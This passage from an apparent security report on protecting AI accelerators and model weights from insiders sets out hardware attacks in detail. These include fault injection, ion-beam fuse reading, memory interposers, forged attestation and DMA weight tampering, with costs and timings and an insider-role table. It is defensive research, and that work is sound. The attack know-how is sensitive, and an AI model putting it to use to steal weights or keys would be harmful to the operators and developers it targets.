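AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen identity keys. On the newest of the three generations, the key depends on the version of the security firmware, so a key stolen through an old flaw becomes useless once verifiers insist on a newer version. In simplified form, with a single version number *v* between 0 and 255, the chip calculates:

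*secret for version v = top secret, hashed 255 − v times*

Firmware at version 10 receives a value that the chip has hashed 245 times. It can hash that value once more to get the secret for version 9, which allows downgrades. To get the secret for version 11, it would have to reverse a hash, which nobody knows how to do. The real scheme chains eight version numbers this way.

The weakness is that the ROM reads the version from a label in the firmware's header. AMD's signature normally guarantees this label, but once the fault had made the ROM accept the researchers' key, they could write any version there. They chose 255, and the ROM then supplied a secret from which they could calculate the key for every possible version.

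Buhren and Krachenfels suggest deriving the secret from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware would then receive a secret unique to it, which no verifier would trust. However, every update would change the key, even one that fixed nothing related to security, and the chip could no longer produce keys for older versions. That inconvenience seems worth accepting for an accelerator that holds valuable weights. A buyer should ask the maker which method the chip uses.

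### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar. It has secure boot, fuses that can disable debugging, and several defences against fault injection, including sensors that halt the chip when they detect a voltage disturbance. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's fuse memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize.

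Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries in January 2025, along with a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip. All five required physical access. A later peer-reviewed paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the attacks could re-enable disabled processor cores and debug ports.

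Aedan Cullen's entry is the most relevant to debug gates. When the RP2350 starts, a hardware circuit reads the security settings, including the one that disables debugging, from the fuses. It also reads a known "guard" value at nearly the same time to detect power faults. If the guard value is read incorrectly, the settings can't be trusted.

Cullen found that when the fuse memory lost power, it could keep returning the last value it had read. He interrupted the power at the right moment, so the circuit received the guard value in place of the real settings. The guard check passed because the guard value was correct, but the same value, when interpreted as settings, allowed debugging. The chip started with its debug port open, whatever the fuses contained.

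The designers could have reduced this risk by choosing a guard value that means "closed" if the circuit reads it as a setting. A more redundant code for the settings would also have helped. In OpenTitan's lifecycle encoding, described earlier, a single value repeated across all the words would probably match no valid state, so the chip would shut down.

The other three fault attacks got past different defences:

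- Marius Muench used a voltage disturbance to skip an instruction in the code that restarts the chip, which then ran code without checking its signature. The designers had hardened the code that receives the restart command, but the function it called assumed that its inputs were safe. Muench described the work as a project of several months with many dead ends.
- Kévin Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and aimed it at the exposed back of the chip. The laser disturbed the signature check without setting off the voltage sensors.
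- Hextree used a small coil to create an electromagnetic pulse above the chip. It caused two precisely timed faults in one boot, which stopped the chip from locking part of its fuse memory.

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how effective its voltage sensors were, how hard it is to cause several faults in one attempt, and how much laser attacks cost.

The company blocked the fault attacks in a revised chip by changing the boot ROM and the circuitry around the fuse memory, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but by then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards. Owners of the old chip can only turn off features that some of the attacks use. A dollar chip is easy to replace, but an operator with 10,000 flawed accelerators would probably have to keep running them.

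### How defences against faults work

Redundant checks make the chip repeat the same decision several times, so one fault isn't enough. Random delays make the fault harder to time. The table estimates the effect of each, assuming that one in 500 well-timed faults defeats a check and that the attacker makes 1,100 attempts an hour, the rate Buhren and Krachenfels reached.

| Defence | Average attempts needed | Average time |
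|---|---|---|
| One check | 500 | 27 minutes |
| One check after a random delay with 100 equally likely lengths | 50,000 | 45 hours |
| Two independent checks | 250,000 | 9.5 days |
| Three independent checks | 125 million | 13 years |

These estimates are optimistic because real checks are rarely independent. If a chip runs the same code twice in quick succession, an attacker who has learned to defeat the first check has a good idea of how to defeat the second. Hextree could trigger its double fault with what Raspberry Pi called reasonable reliability. It also found that it could measure the RP2350's random delays from outside the chip, which would let an attacker adjust for them. Redundancy helps more if the second check uses different code, or hardware in another part of the chip.

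Good code also avoids representing a decision as a single 0 or 1, as discussed in the section on lifecycle states. It can check that each loop ran the right number of times and count completed steps, so that a skipped instruction leaves the count wrong. These measures work against any method of causing faults, but they make the code slower and harder to review. Muench's attack shows that hardening has to cover every function that can lead to unverified code.

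Sensors can detect the disturbance itself. A voltage sensor compares the supply with a reference and raises an alarm if it drops too far or too fast. A clock sensor compares the incoming clock with an oscillator inside the chip. The threshold is hard to choose because a sensor that is too sensitive will stop the chip during normal operation, while one that isn't sensitive enough will miss attacks. False alarms are a particular concern for accelerators because their power draw can change sharply when thousands of circuits start working at the same time. Even at their most sensitive setting, the RP2350's sensors missed enough voltage faults to make an attack practical.

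A sensor also protects only the area around it. Laser and electromagnetic faults can affect a tiny part of the chip while the voltage at the sensor stays normal. Buhren and Krachenfels point to an NVIDIA patent for circuits in separate parts of a chip that monitor each other's voltage. They consider the idea promising, though not able to catch every disturbance. The patent doesn't show that any NVIDIA product contains such a circuit, so a buyer would have to ask whether one does.

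Limiting the number of attempts is a simpler defence. OpenTitan's lifecycle controller accepts 24 token attempts. If each attempt had a one in 500 chance of success, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of defeating a single check before reaching the limit. Secure boot usually has no such limit, because a chip that permanently locked itself after a few failed boots would be easy to sabotage. An operator can get some of the same benefit by monitoring restarts. If a server restarts hundreds of times in an hour, an alarm should go to someone other than the technician on site.

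Some faults can be induced without physical access. Buhren and Krachenfels cite earlier research in which software used a processor's own voltage controls to disturb protected code on Intel chips. Closing the software interface stopped those attacks, but a later team led by Zitai Chen got the same effect by connecting wires to the voltage regulator. An operator should find out whether an administrator, or the BMC, can change an accelerator's voltage or clock beyond safe limits, because this may let a server administrator attempt an attack that would otherwise need a technician.

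### Reading fuses under a microscope

A fuse changes physically when someone programs it, so a good enough microscope may be able to show its value. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, compare the main types:

| Type | What programming does | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser fuse | A laser cuts a metal strip on the top layer | An ordinary optical microscope |
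| Metal fuse | A strong current melts a thin wire | An electron microscope, after removing the layers above |
| Silicide fuse | A strong current displaces the metal-rich coating on a silicon strip | An electron microscope, after removing the layers above |
| Gate-oxide antifuse | A high voltage punctures a very thin layer of insulation | A specialised electron microscope, one small sample at a time |

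Modern antifuses had a reputation for being almost unreadable. The puncture is too small for a normal electron microscope, and a laboratory quoted the researchers about $3,000 to prepare and image one sample with a more powerful one. At that price, reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. The supplier of the RP2350's fuse memory claimed that detecting its contents by physical attack was "virtually impossible".

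Zonenberg and his colleagues at the security company IOActive found a much cheaper method, the fourth entry in the Raspberry Pi challenge. They removed the chip's packaging and polished away the wiring above the fuses. Then they scanned the fuses with a focused ion beam, an instrument chip makers use to find defects. The beam leaves electric charge on the surface. The charge drains away at programmed fuses, which look bright, and builds up at blank ones, which look dark. The team imaged a 4,096-bit section of the memory in about an hour.

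The method is limited on this chip because two fuses share each contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. If the key is next to blank fuses, which the researchers think is common, the image reveals the whole key. If it is next to random data that the attacker doesn't know, the attacker can be sure of only about a quarter of the key bits, which must be 0 because their pairs look dark. For a 256-bit key, that leaves about 192 uncertain bits, each with a two-thirds chance of being 1. This is equivalent to a 176-bit key, which has far too many possibilities to try. The researchers are working on ways to read the two fuses separately.

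*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, a white paper from the same team (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips, then one to two days for each target. An ion beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory charged $200 an hour for one and $165 an hour for an operator, so an eight-hour day would cost about $2,900.

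The process destroys the chip, and preparation sometimes fails. If every chip contains the same key, the attacker can buy several and try again, but if each chip has its own key, the attacker has only one chance to get the one they want.

An attacker who recovers a shared unlock key by reading a chip's fuses can use it on other machines, and one who recovers an identity secret such as the UDS can forge attestation reports. Reading the fuses doesn't open the port on the original chip, because that chip no longer works.

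### Keeping secrets out of readable fuses

The most effective defence is to store nothing in the fuses that would help an attacker elsewhere. Caliptra's production unlock and OpenTitan's lifecycle tokens come close to this, because the fuses hold only hashes.

A chip still needs at least one secret to prove its identity, and designers have several ways to protect it:

- **Storing each bit with its opposite.** If one fuse in each pair holds the bit and the other holds the reverse, every pair looks bright in IOActive's images. Zonenberg and colleagues expect better methods to defeat this eventually. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing a larger block of data in this way and hashing it to produce the key, so that an attacker has to read every bit correctly.
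- **Encrypting the fuses.** The attacker then also has to find the decryption circuit among millions of logic gates. But this protection can fail too. Positive Technologies reports that one of its researchers used old Intel flaws to get past the encryption on a chipset key held in fuses.
- **Battery-backed memory.** The chip keeps the secret in ordinary memory and erases it when it detects tampering. This suits specialised security equipment better than an accelerator, because a flat battery would erase the chip's identity.
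- **Deriving the secret from the chip itself.** A physically unclonable function produces a number from tiny manufacturing differences, so the secret exists only while the chip is running. An attacker who controls the running chip could still get it.

The revised RP2350 didn't fix the microscopy problem, which is in the fuse memory itself. Instead, Raspberry Pi promised guidance on storing secrets more safely. An accelerator maker that buys its fuse memory from a supplier may be in the same position, so a buyer should ask what type of fuse the chip uses and whether anyone has tried to read it with an ion beam.

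### How far the results apply to accelerators

The Intel case is the most relevant to AI training hardware, because firmware flaws don't depend on a chip's size or manufacturing process. Hopper GPUs have several internal processors that run signed firmware, and any that controls a debug gate could have a similar bug. The specific Intel flaws are old and have patches, so they mainly matter to operators with old host processors.

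The AMD result is the best available evidence on large server chips. It shows that a powerful processor with a complex power supply can still have a security processor that an attacker can disturb at low cost. Accelerators also depend on voltage regulators on the board, so the same general approach could plausibly work on them. However, the tests covered processors from 2021 and earlier, and the exact attack depended on how AMD's boot ROM worked. A current accelerator could have better sensors and hardened code, or it could be just as weak, and makers publish too little for a buyer to tell without testing it.

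The RP2350 results are a weaker guide to how long an attack on an accelerator would take. The microcontroller's die measures about 5.5 square millimetres, while the largest accelerator dies measure around 800. An attacker with a laser would have to remove a heavy cooler, get through complex packaging and find a tiny security circuit in a huge chip. The design lessons apply more widely: sensors miss localised faults, delays can leak, and a guard value can turn into an open setting.

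The main uncertainty about microscopy is whether it would work on chips made with finer processes. Zonenberg and colleagues demonstrated their method on a 40-nanometre chip and expect it to work on many other antifuse memories, but Raspberry Pi notes that they had not yet tested it on any others. Accelerators use much finer processes, which would make the chips harder to prepare and image. Taking the chip to a laboratory also means disconnecting it, which would erase the weights in HBM, so an insider would do this to steal keys.

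### Which insiders could carry out each attack

The table applies these attacks to the five insider roles introduced at the beginning. An asterisk marks an estimate; the other figures come from the experiments on AMD and Raspberry Pi chips. All of the detection ratings are estimates for an operator who monitors restarts, tracks parts and checks firmware versions. The supplier's employee is best placed to use microscopy, because a failure analysis laboratory may already own an ion beam instrument and has a legitimate reason to take chips apart.

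| Role and attack | Access needed | Time | Cost | Chance of detection* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician, firmware flaw | A server that runs or accepts flawed firmware | Hours, if an exploit exists* | Under $1,000* | Medium |
| Technician, induced fault | An open server and time alone with it | Under 4 hours to prepare, then 13.5–46.5 minutes on average (AMD); weeks or months to develop for a new chip* | About $42 in equipment (AMD); thousands of dollars for a new chip* | High with a second person present, low without |
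| Technician, fuse reading | Permission or opportunity to remove an accelerator | 1–2 weeks to learn, 1–2 days per chip (RP2350); months for an accelerator* | About $2,900 per day of instrument time, plus the lost accelerator | High, unless the part was due for scrap |
| Server administrator, firmware flaw | Update rights or control of the BMC | Minutes to hours, if an exploit exists* | Almost nothing* | Medium |
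| Server administrator, induced fault | Software control of voltage or clock, or a technician's help | Weeks to months* | Under $1,000* | Medium, because of repeated crashes |
| Server administrator, fuse reading | Not possible without someone to remove the chip | – | – | – |
| Firmware engineer, firmware flaw | Permission to change code that the maker signs | Weeks, until the next release* | Almost nothing* | Low if the flaw looks like an honest mistake |
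| Firmware engineer, induced fault | Test boards, plus a technician to reach the target | Weeks to months* | Thousands of dollars* | Low during development, higher at the target |
| Firmware engineer, fuse reading | Someone else to supply the target chip | Months* | Tens of thousands of dollars* | High |
| Holder of unlock keys, any attack | Little reason to try, since misusing a valid key is easier | – | – | – |
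| Supplier's employee, firmware flaw | Internal tools and knowledge of unpatched flaws | Days to weeks* | Almost nothing* | Low |
| Supplier's employee, induced fault | Returned parts and a laboratory | Weeks* | Almost nothing, with the employer's equipment* | Low |
| Supplier's employee, fuse reading | Returned or scrapped parts and an ion beam instrument | Days per chip after months of development* | Almost nothing, with the employer's equipment* | Low |

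## Insider attacks that leave the debug port closed

A debug gate controls access through one route into a chip. Data also passes through memory slots, network cards and links to other chips, and an insider can attack these while every debug port stays closed. Some of these attacks also give the insider keys for forging the reports that operators use to check that the ports are closed.

### Devices on the memory bus

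A host processor keeps most of its data on memory modules that plug into slots on the server board. Some processors encrypt this data before sending it to the modules. AMD's SEV, described in the previous section, works this way. Intel's SGX does the same for part of a program, and its TDX does so for a whole virtual machine. Engineers call these protected areas trusted execution environments (TEEs).

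In 2025, academic teams published three attacks on TEEs. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Target | Access | Result | Equipment cost | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Physical | Attestation key | Under $1,000 | Physical security |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical | Reading and changing SGX-protected memory; bypassing SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Physical security; integrity checks on newer Intel processors |
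| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Physical security |

The WireTap cost comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the Battering RAM cost comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities behind that attack. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their interposer from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

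*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM largely to one design choice. The processor always encrypts a given value at a given address to the same ciphertext, although it mixes the address into the encryption so that the same value looks different elsewhere in memory. If a location only ever holds one of 16 values, an observer will see at most 16 ciphertexts there. An observer who works out which ciphertext matches which value can read the location without the encryption key. Cryptographic code often processes a secret key a few bits at a time, so these repetitions can reveal that secret key.

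Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead of just watching it. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives the attacker a second route to protected data. The same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, did this with $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD responded with fixes. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the new attack defeats those fixes because it creates the overlap while the machine is running, so a check at startup doesn't detect it.

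These attacks are better suited to stealing keys than whole models. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel, on a type of server that needs at least 16 channels to use TDX. None of the three attacks reads an accelerator's HBM, which is inside the package and has no slot for an interposer. But during training, the host's memory may hold training data, copies of the weights being saved to storage, and the keys that encrypt disks and network connections.

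An attacker gains much more from tapping one server if other servers share its key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one computer in a blockchain network and used it to obtain a master key that every validator in the network shared. A training cluster whose hosts all hold the same storage key would have the same weakness.

### The vendors' position and the researchers' reply

Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope. It says it had already explained in 2021 that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for either attack. Intel kept to this position after *TEE.fail* (2025) extended WireTap to newer Xeon processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to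 release mitigations for TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the server's operator, while the manufacturers rely on that operator for physical security. The equipment costs less than $1,000, which also weakens some of those customers' earlier view that physical attacks require expensive laboratory work.

Intel's position is consistent, and it is reasonable for a building where only trustworthy people can touch the servers. It doesn't help an AI developer whose threat model includes its own technicians. That developer should treat memory encryption as a useful extra layer and rely on the two-person rule to keep interposers out.

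A complete fix would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption engine through an update. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by producing a different ciphertext on every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued the earlier design partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic in 2026. Newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against interference like Battering RAM's. Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

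### What a stolen attestation key can claim

Someone with a stolen attestation key, like the ones that Buhren and Krachenfels extracted from AMD processors, can sign a report that shows approved firmware and closed debug ports, whatever the real state of the machine. The fresh random number in the request doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can sign that too.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key that certifies other attestation keys. The machine they extracted it from was in Intel's "UpToDate" status, which is supposed to indicate a fully patched and trustworthy system. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at this highest trust level. A careful verifier would also compare the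 measurements with a list of approved values, but the attacker could copy values from that list.

The researchers also defeated checks on NVIDIA GPUs by using a forged processor report, without needing to break the GPU's own key. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running two applications, a notebook tool and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection.

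An insider could use the same approach to hide an open debug port. When Caliptra enters debug mode, it loses its real identity, so its report should fail. But if the verifier doesn't check which accelerator belongs in which server, the insider could forward a good report from another accelerator, together with a forged report for the host. The server might then receive weights while a debugger is attached.

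The most practical defence is a list of the exact processors and accelerators an operator owns, including which ones are installed together. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in known secure locations, and Intel says that owners can identify their platforms by the certificates they hold. With such a list, an attacker can't use a key from a server bought second-hand and has to steal one from a machine on the list. For TEE.fail, that requires both physical access and control of the operating system, which a well-run data centre gives to different people.

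Software flaws can weaken that separation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Epyc Milan processors. The attack uses a firmware flaw to take over the security processor, then exploits weak access controls in the fuse controller to extract the secret seed used to derive the chip's attestation keys. A server administrator might be able to do this without a technician's help or the microscope usually needed to read fuses.

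An accelerator maker can protect identity keys from memory-bus attacks by never letting the keys leave the chip. Intel's certification key was exposed because the protected program that uses it runs in main memory. Caliptra keeps its keys in a vault inside the chip, where an interposer can't observe them.

### Changing a model through a network card

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changes a model's answers by altering its weights in memory. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, describes two examples. In one, the researchers greatly increased the probability a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

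The demonstration used an NVIDIA computing platform. The attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and modify code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium says this takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. One way to get in is through the flaws Moore found in BMCs, and many BMCs are poorly isolated (see the section on listing ports).

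An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know about. The spokesperson also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered them credible and the attack essentially the same as other direct memory access (DMA) attacks.

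NVIDIA's response and Eclypsium's result are compatible. The usual protection is an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Operators sometimes relax these limits for speed, so an inventory of debug ports should also record each server's IOMMU setting and who can change it.

The accelerator's own memory needs similar protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices access HBM directly, and that its confidential computing mode blocked this access at the time. But the mode covered only a single server, which is too small for a large training run. A buyer should ask whether the current version works across the whole cluster.

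Tampering may be harder to detect during training. An operator can check a finished model by comparing the hash of its weights with that of the approved file, but weights in training change at every step, so there is no approved value to compare them with. If several groups of accelerators hold copies of the same weights, the operator can compare the copies with one another. Without this comparison, an altered weight could end up in a saved checkpoint and affect every later version of the model.

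Access through a DPU could also make theft much faster. One terabyte takes about 44 hours to copy over the JTAG wire assumed at the beginning, but 10 seconds through a network card running at 800 gigabits per second. The SL5 draft addresses this with hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, the same terabyte would take 93 days. A 256-bit key would still get out in less than a millisecond, so the limit does not protect keys.

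### Parts altered before delivery

Before a server reaches the data centre, a supplier's employee could install an interposer at the factory, or a thief could install one in transit. Attackers could also replace a part with a counterfeit or alter a chip's design before manufacture.

An operator should be able to detect a swapped accelerator by comparing its identity certificate with the maker's delivery list. An X-ray or a comparison with a reference board may reveal an extra component on a board. Memory modules are harder to check because ordinary ones have no cryptographic identity. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes giving each module a private key that never leaves it. The module would prove its identity whenever the server powers up or someone replaces a module, and then agree on a new shared key with the processor. This would expose a counterfeit module and make tampering on the bus detectable,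 but an interposer that only reads traffic could relay the whole exchange unnoticed.

An altered chip is the worst case, because the debug gate itself could be altered. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They therefore want chip providers to use anti-tamper methods during design, manufacture and integration, and in the finished product. They recommend lists of approved manufacturers and suggest the US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components. Private companies normally can't use that programme unless they're working on a government contract.

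Inspecting a sample works better against widespread tampering than against a targeted attack. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 accelerators and inspects 300 at random with a method that never misses an alteration. The buyer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered accelerator if 100 are altered, but only a 3% chance if one is. NIST's text in the SL5 draft suggests warning signs that could justify a closer look, such as a change in packaging, factory location or seller.

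Even a thorough inspection needs something to compare the chip with. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source security processor so that outsiders can check physical scans of randomly selected chips against the published design. They also suggest using three processors from different makers and accepting the majority result. A buyer of a proprietary accelerator can use neither method for the main chip and has to rely on the maker's own checks.

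### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A single enclosure can protect the memory slots, board connections and debug connectors. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding one detects the intrusion and acts, for example by erasing the keys inside. The walls may contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills or cuts through them. A battery keeps the sensors working when the server has no power.

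Petrie and Aarne describe such an enclosure as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal for letting AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing their research. In that setting the owner may be the attacker, so the enclosure may have to disable the accelerator permanently. An operator guarding against its own staff can have the enclosure erase only the keys and data, which protects the weights. A false alarm then means losing some work rather than an expensive chip.

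Small security modules have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. They still think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they couldn't estimate the cost per device. Since the SL5 draft assumes that kind of attacker, an enclosure can give guards time to respond but can't replace them.

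Cooling is the main difficulty in adapting these enclosures to accelerators, which can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat each. Air cooling needs openings in the walls, and liquid cooling needs pipes or a heat exchanger. The enclosure also makes repairs harder, especially if it contains many accelerators. Assuming each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 34% in an enclosure of eight and 98% in a rack of 72. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place, but would have to pay for hardware that is often idle.

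Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would find a cost increase above 1–2% burdensome in normal conditions, but might accept 5% to satisfy regulations, or 20% with strong support from senior leaders. Petrie and Aarne also expect modified accelerators to take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the time a maker starts work, to replace older chips in frontier AI development. An enclosure around an existing tray or rack could be ready sooner.

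The SL5 draft's tamper-protection rule covers compute cores, accelerator memory and anywhere else that confidential data is unencrypted, and lets each organisation choose the mechanism. The rule may not cover the host's memory modules because their contents are encrypted, even though TEE.fail can extract keys from them. An operator that relies on the host's TEE should include the processor and its memory slots in the enclosure.

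Connections between enclosures need encryption, which the draft requires for links between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's NVLink connections to other accelerators would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. Encrypting all traffic on its PCIe connections, which include the route to the wider network, would take about 0.5%. Both overheads seem reasonable for protecting the data that accelerators exchange during training.

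An enclosure also complicates repairs. If the debug connector is inside, even a technician with an authorised unlock can't reach it without triggering the tamper response. If the maker brings the connector out through the wall, the debug gate again has to protect it. For most operators, the simplest choice is to keep the connector inside and erase everything before opening the enclosure for repair.

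### Which insiders the gate stops

A sound debug gate stops a technician who has only a probe and a few minutes alone with a server. It also stops someone who holds unlock keys but is acting alone and has no other way to reach the data, provided that each unlock needs a second organisation's signature.

A more determined technician can use interposers or swapped parts instead. These usually take more preparation and leave a physical object that an inspection might find, so the gate still makes the attack riskier. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the technician may have to get from someone else.

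The gate offers less protection against a server administrator. It blocks remote debugging through the BMC, but the administrator may still be able to read or change memory through a DPU if the memory protections are off. A firmware engineer doesn't need a debug port either, because malicious code in signed firmware can read the accelerator's memory directly.

A supplier's employee can no longer simply ship an accelerator with its debug port open, because the buyer can check the lifecycle state on delivery. The employee may instead alter the board or the chip, and someone with access to the chip's design could change the gate that controls the port before the buyer has anything to test.

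## Testing that the ports are closed and proving it remotely

Evidence that a debug gate works can come from design documents, tests on sample devices and the signed reports each accelerator produces in service. A buyer needs all three, because a design review won't catch a fuse the factory forgot to program, and a test on one device is weak evidence that no other unit in the shipment was altered.

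An acceptance procedure could go as follows:

1. The buyer writes the tests and pass criteria into the purchase contract. The contract also requires the vendor to supply design documents, simulation results and a few laboratory units with known unlock keys.
2. The buyer or an independent laboratory reviews the design.
3. The laboratory scans sample devices during every kind of reset and recovery.
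4. It sends the samples invalid unlock requests and confirms that they refuse each one.
5. When the shipment arrives, staff check the identity, lifecycle state and ports of every device.
6. Staff repeat the relevant checks after each firmware update or repair, and the operator requests an attestation report before sending weights to a machine.

This fits the NIST control behind the SL5 draft's acceptance rule. As Thiergart and colleagues reproduce it, the control requires an assessment before selection, acceptance, modification or update, and outside experts may do it. But the draft's list of tests leaves out debug ports, so the buyer has to add tests for them.

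### Reviewing the design

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of typical mistakes in software and hardware. Five entries make a useful checklist for debug ports:

| Entry | Weakness | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1191 | The debug port has missing or faulty access control | What blocks a tool that connects at each stage of the boot? |
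| CWE-1244 | A debug level gives access to something it shouldn't | Which levels expose HBM, and who holds their keys? |
| CWE-1234 | A debug mode overrides a lock | Which locked registers can a debugger rewrite? |
| CWE-1272 | Secrets remain on the chip when debugging starts | What confirms that the memory is clear before the port opens? |
| CWE-1193 | A processor core starts before access controls are on | Which components can use the internal bus before the debug policy locks? |

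CWE-1191 and CWE-1244 are easy to confuse. CWE-1191 applies when a chip opens a debug port without checking the unlock request, and CWE-1244 applies when it checks every request correctly but lets the lowest debug level read HBM.

CWE-1191, *On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control*, warns against relying on secrecy. Some designers hide debug pins in the inner layers of the circuit board because the chip has no authorisation, but anyone who reaches those pins can access the chip. Withholding the documentation for private registers isn't sufficient either. A vendor therefore fails the review if it answers the first question in the table with "nobody outside the company knows the commands".

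### Two flawed password checks

CWE illustrates the weakness with code from HACK@DAC, a 2021 hardware security competition that used a deliberately flawed version of OpenPiton, an open processor design. The flawed version requires a password for JTAG access, which it checks by calculating a keyed hash of the password and comparing the result with a stored value.

One flaw is that the design never limits wrong guesses. The corrected code refuses further attempts after three wrong guesses. The other flaw is that the design uses only the last 32 bits of a 512-bit password and fills the remaining 480 with zeros. A 32-bit value has about 4.3 billion possibilities, so an attacker who could make a million guesses a second would need at most 72 minutes to try them all.

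A basic test would miss both flaws, because the right password opens the port and an obviously wrong one doesn't. A better test is to try the right password with one bit changed. A sound chip would reject all 512 such variants, but the flawed one would accept 480.

The same method works on signed requests. Caliptra's unlock reply is 7,500 bytes, so a tester can make 60,000 versions that each differ from a valid reply by one bit. If every attempt requires a ten-second restart, trying them all takes about a week. Each attempt needs a fresh challenge and a new signature, so the laboratory should automate the signing with test keys. The chip may legitimately ignore reserved or padding bytes, but the vendor should be able to explain every changed reply that the chip accepts.

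### Simulation, formal verification and fuzzing

Simulation runs a software model of the chip with chosen inputs. It can test small circuits completely. For example, the rule that combines Caliptra's lifecycle signal with eight approved-level bits and eight override bits has 17 input bits, so a simulator can easily try all 131,072 combinations.

It can't try every sequence of events, though. If those 17 bits could change freely on each of 100 clock cycles, there would be 2^1,700 possible sequences. Formal verification deals with this by using mathematics to prove that a property always holds, or to find a sequence that breaks it. The buyer can ask the vendor to prove properties such as these:

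- On a production chip, the debug-enable signal stays low unless the chip has approved an unlock since the last cold reset.
- Once the debug policy locks, it can't change before the next cold reset.
- The port never opens before the memory reports that it is clear.

A proof holds only when its assumptions are true. Signature checks are usually too complex for these tools, so engineers often replace the checker with a block that can output pass or fail at any time. The proof then shows only that the gate responds correctly to that output, so it would miss errors in the checker itself, such as the flaw in which Caliptra's ROM accepted replies meant for another device. The buyer should ask for the assumptions as well as the result, and particularly whether the proof allows for faults in the wires that carry the lifecycle signals.

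Fuzzing sends a system large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and looks for unexpected behaviour. It works on finished chips and doesn't require the source code. CWE rates it as moderately effective for debug ports. The choice of inputs matters. In the OpenPiton example, random guessing would take about two billion attempts on average to open the port, whereas altering a valid password would probably reveal the flaw on the first attempt. The fuzzer also has to check whether the port has opened, because a chip that wrongly grants access may show no other sign of a fault.

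### Scanning during every reset

The laboratory should scan a production chip during a cold reset, a warm reset, a watchdog reset, recovery and a failed signature check, and while the host is off but standby power is on. It should run each of these six scans twice, once with the debug-intent pin low and once with it high, for a total of twelve tests. With the pin high, the chip may accept an unlock request, but the protected functions should stay closed until the chip approves the request.

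The scan has to begin when the power comes on. CWE cites CVE-2019-18827, a flaw that left a device's JTAG port enabled while its boot ROM was running. An attacker could extract encryption keys during that period, although a scan after the boot might have found the port closed. A tool that checks once a second has a 1% chance on each boot of catching a port that is open for 10 milliseconds, while one that checks every millisecond should catch it every time.

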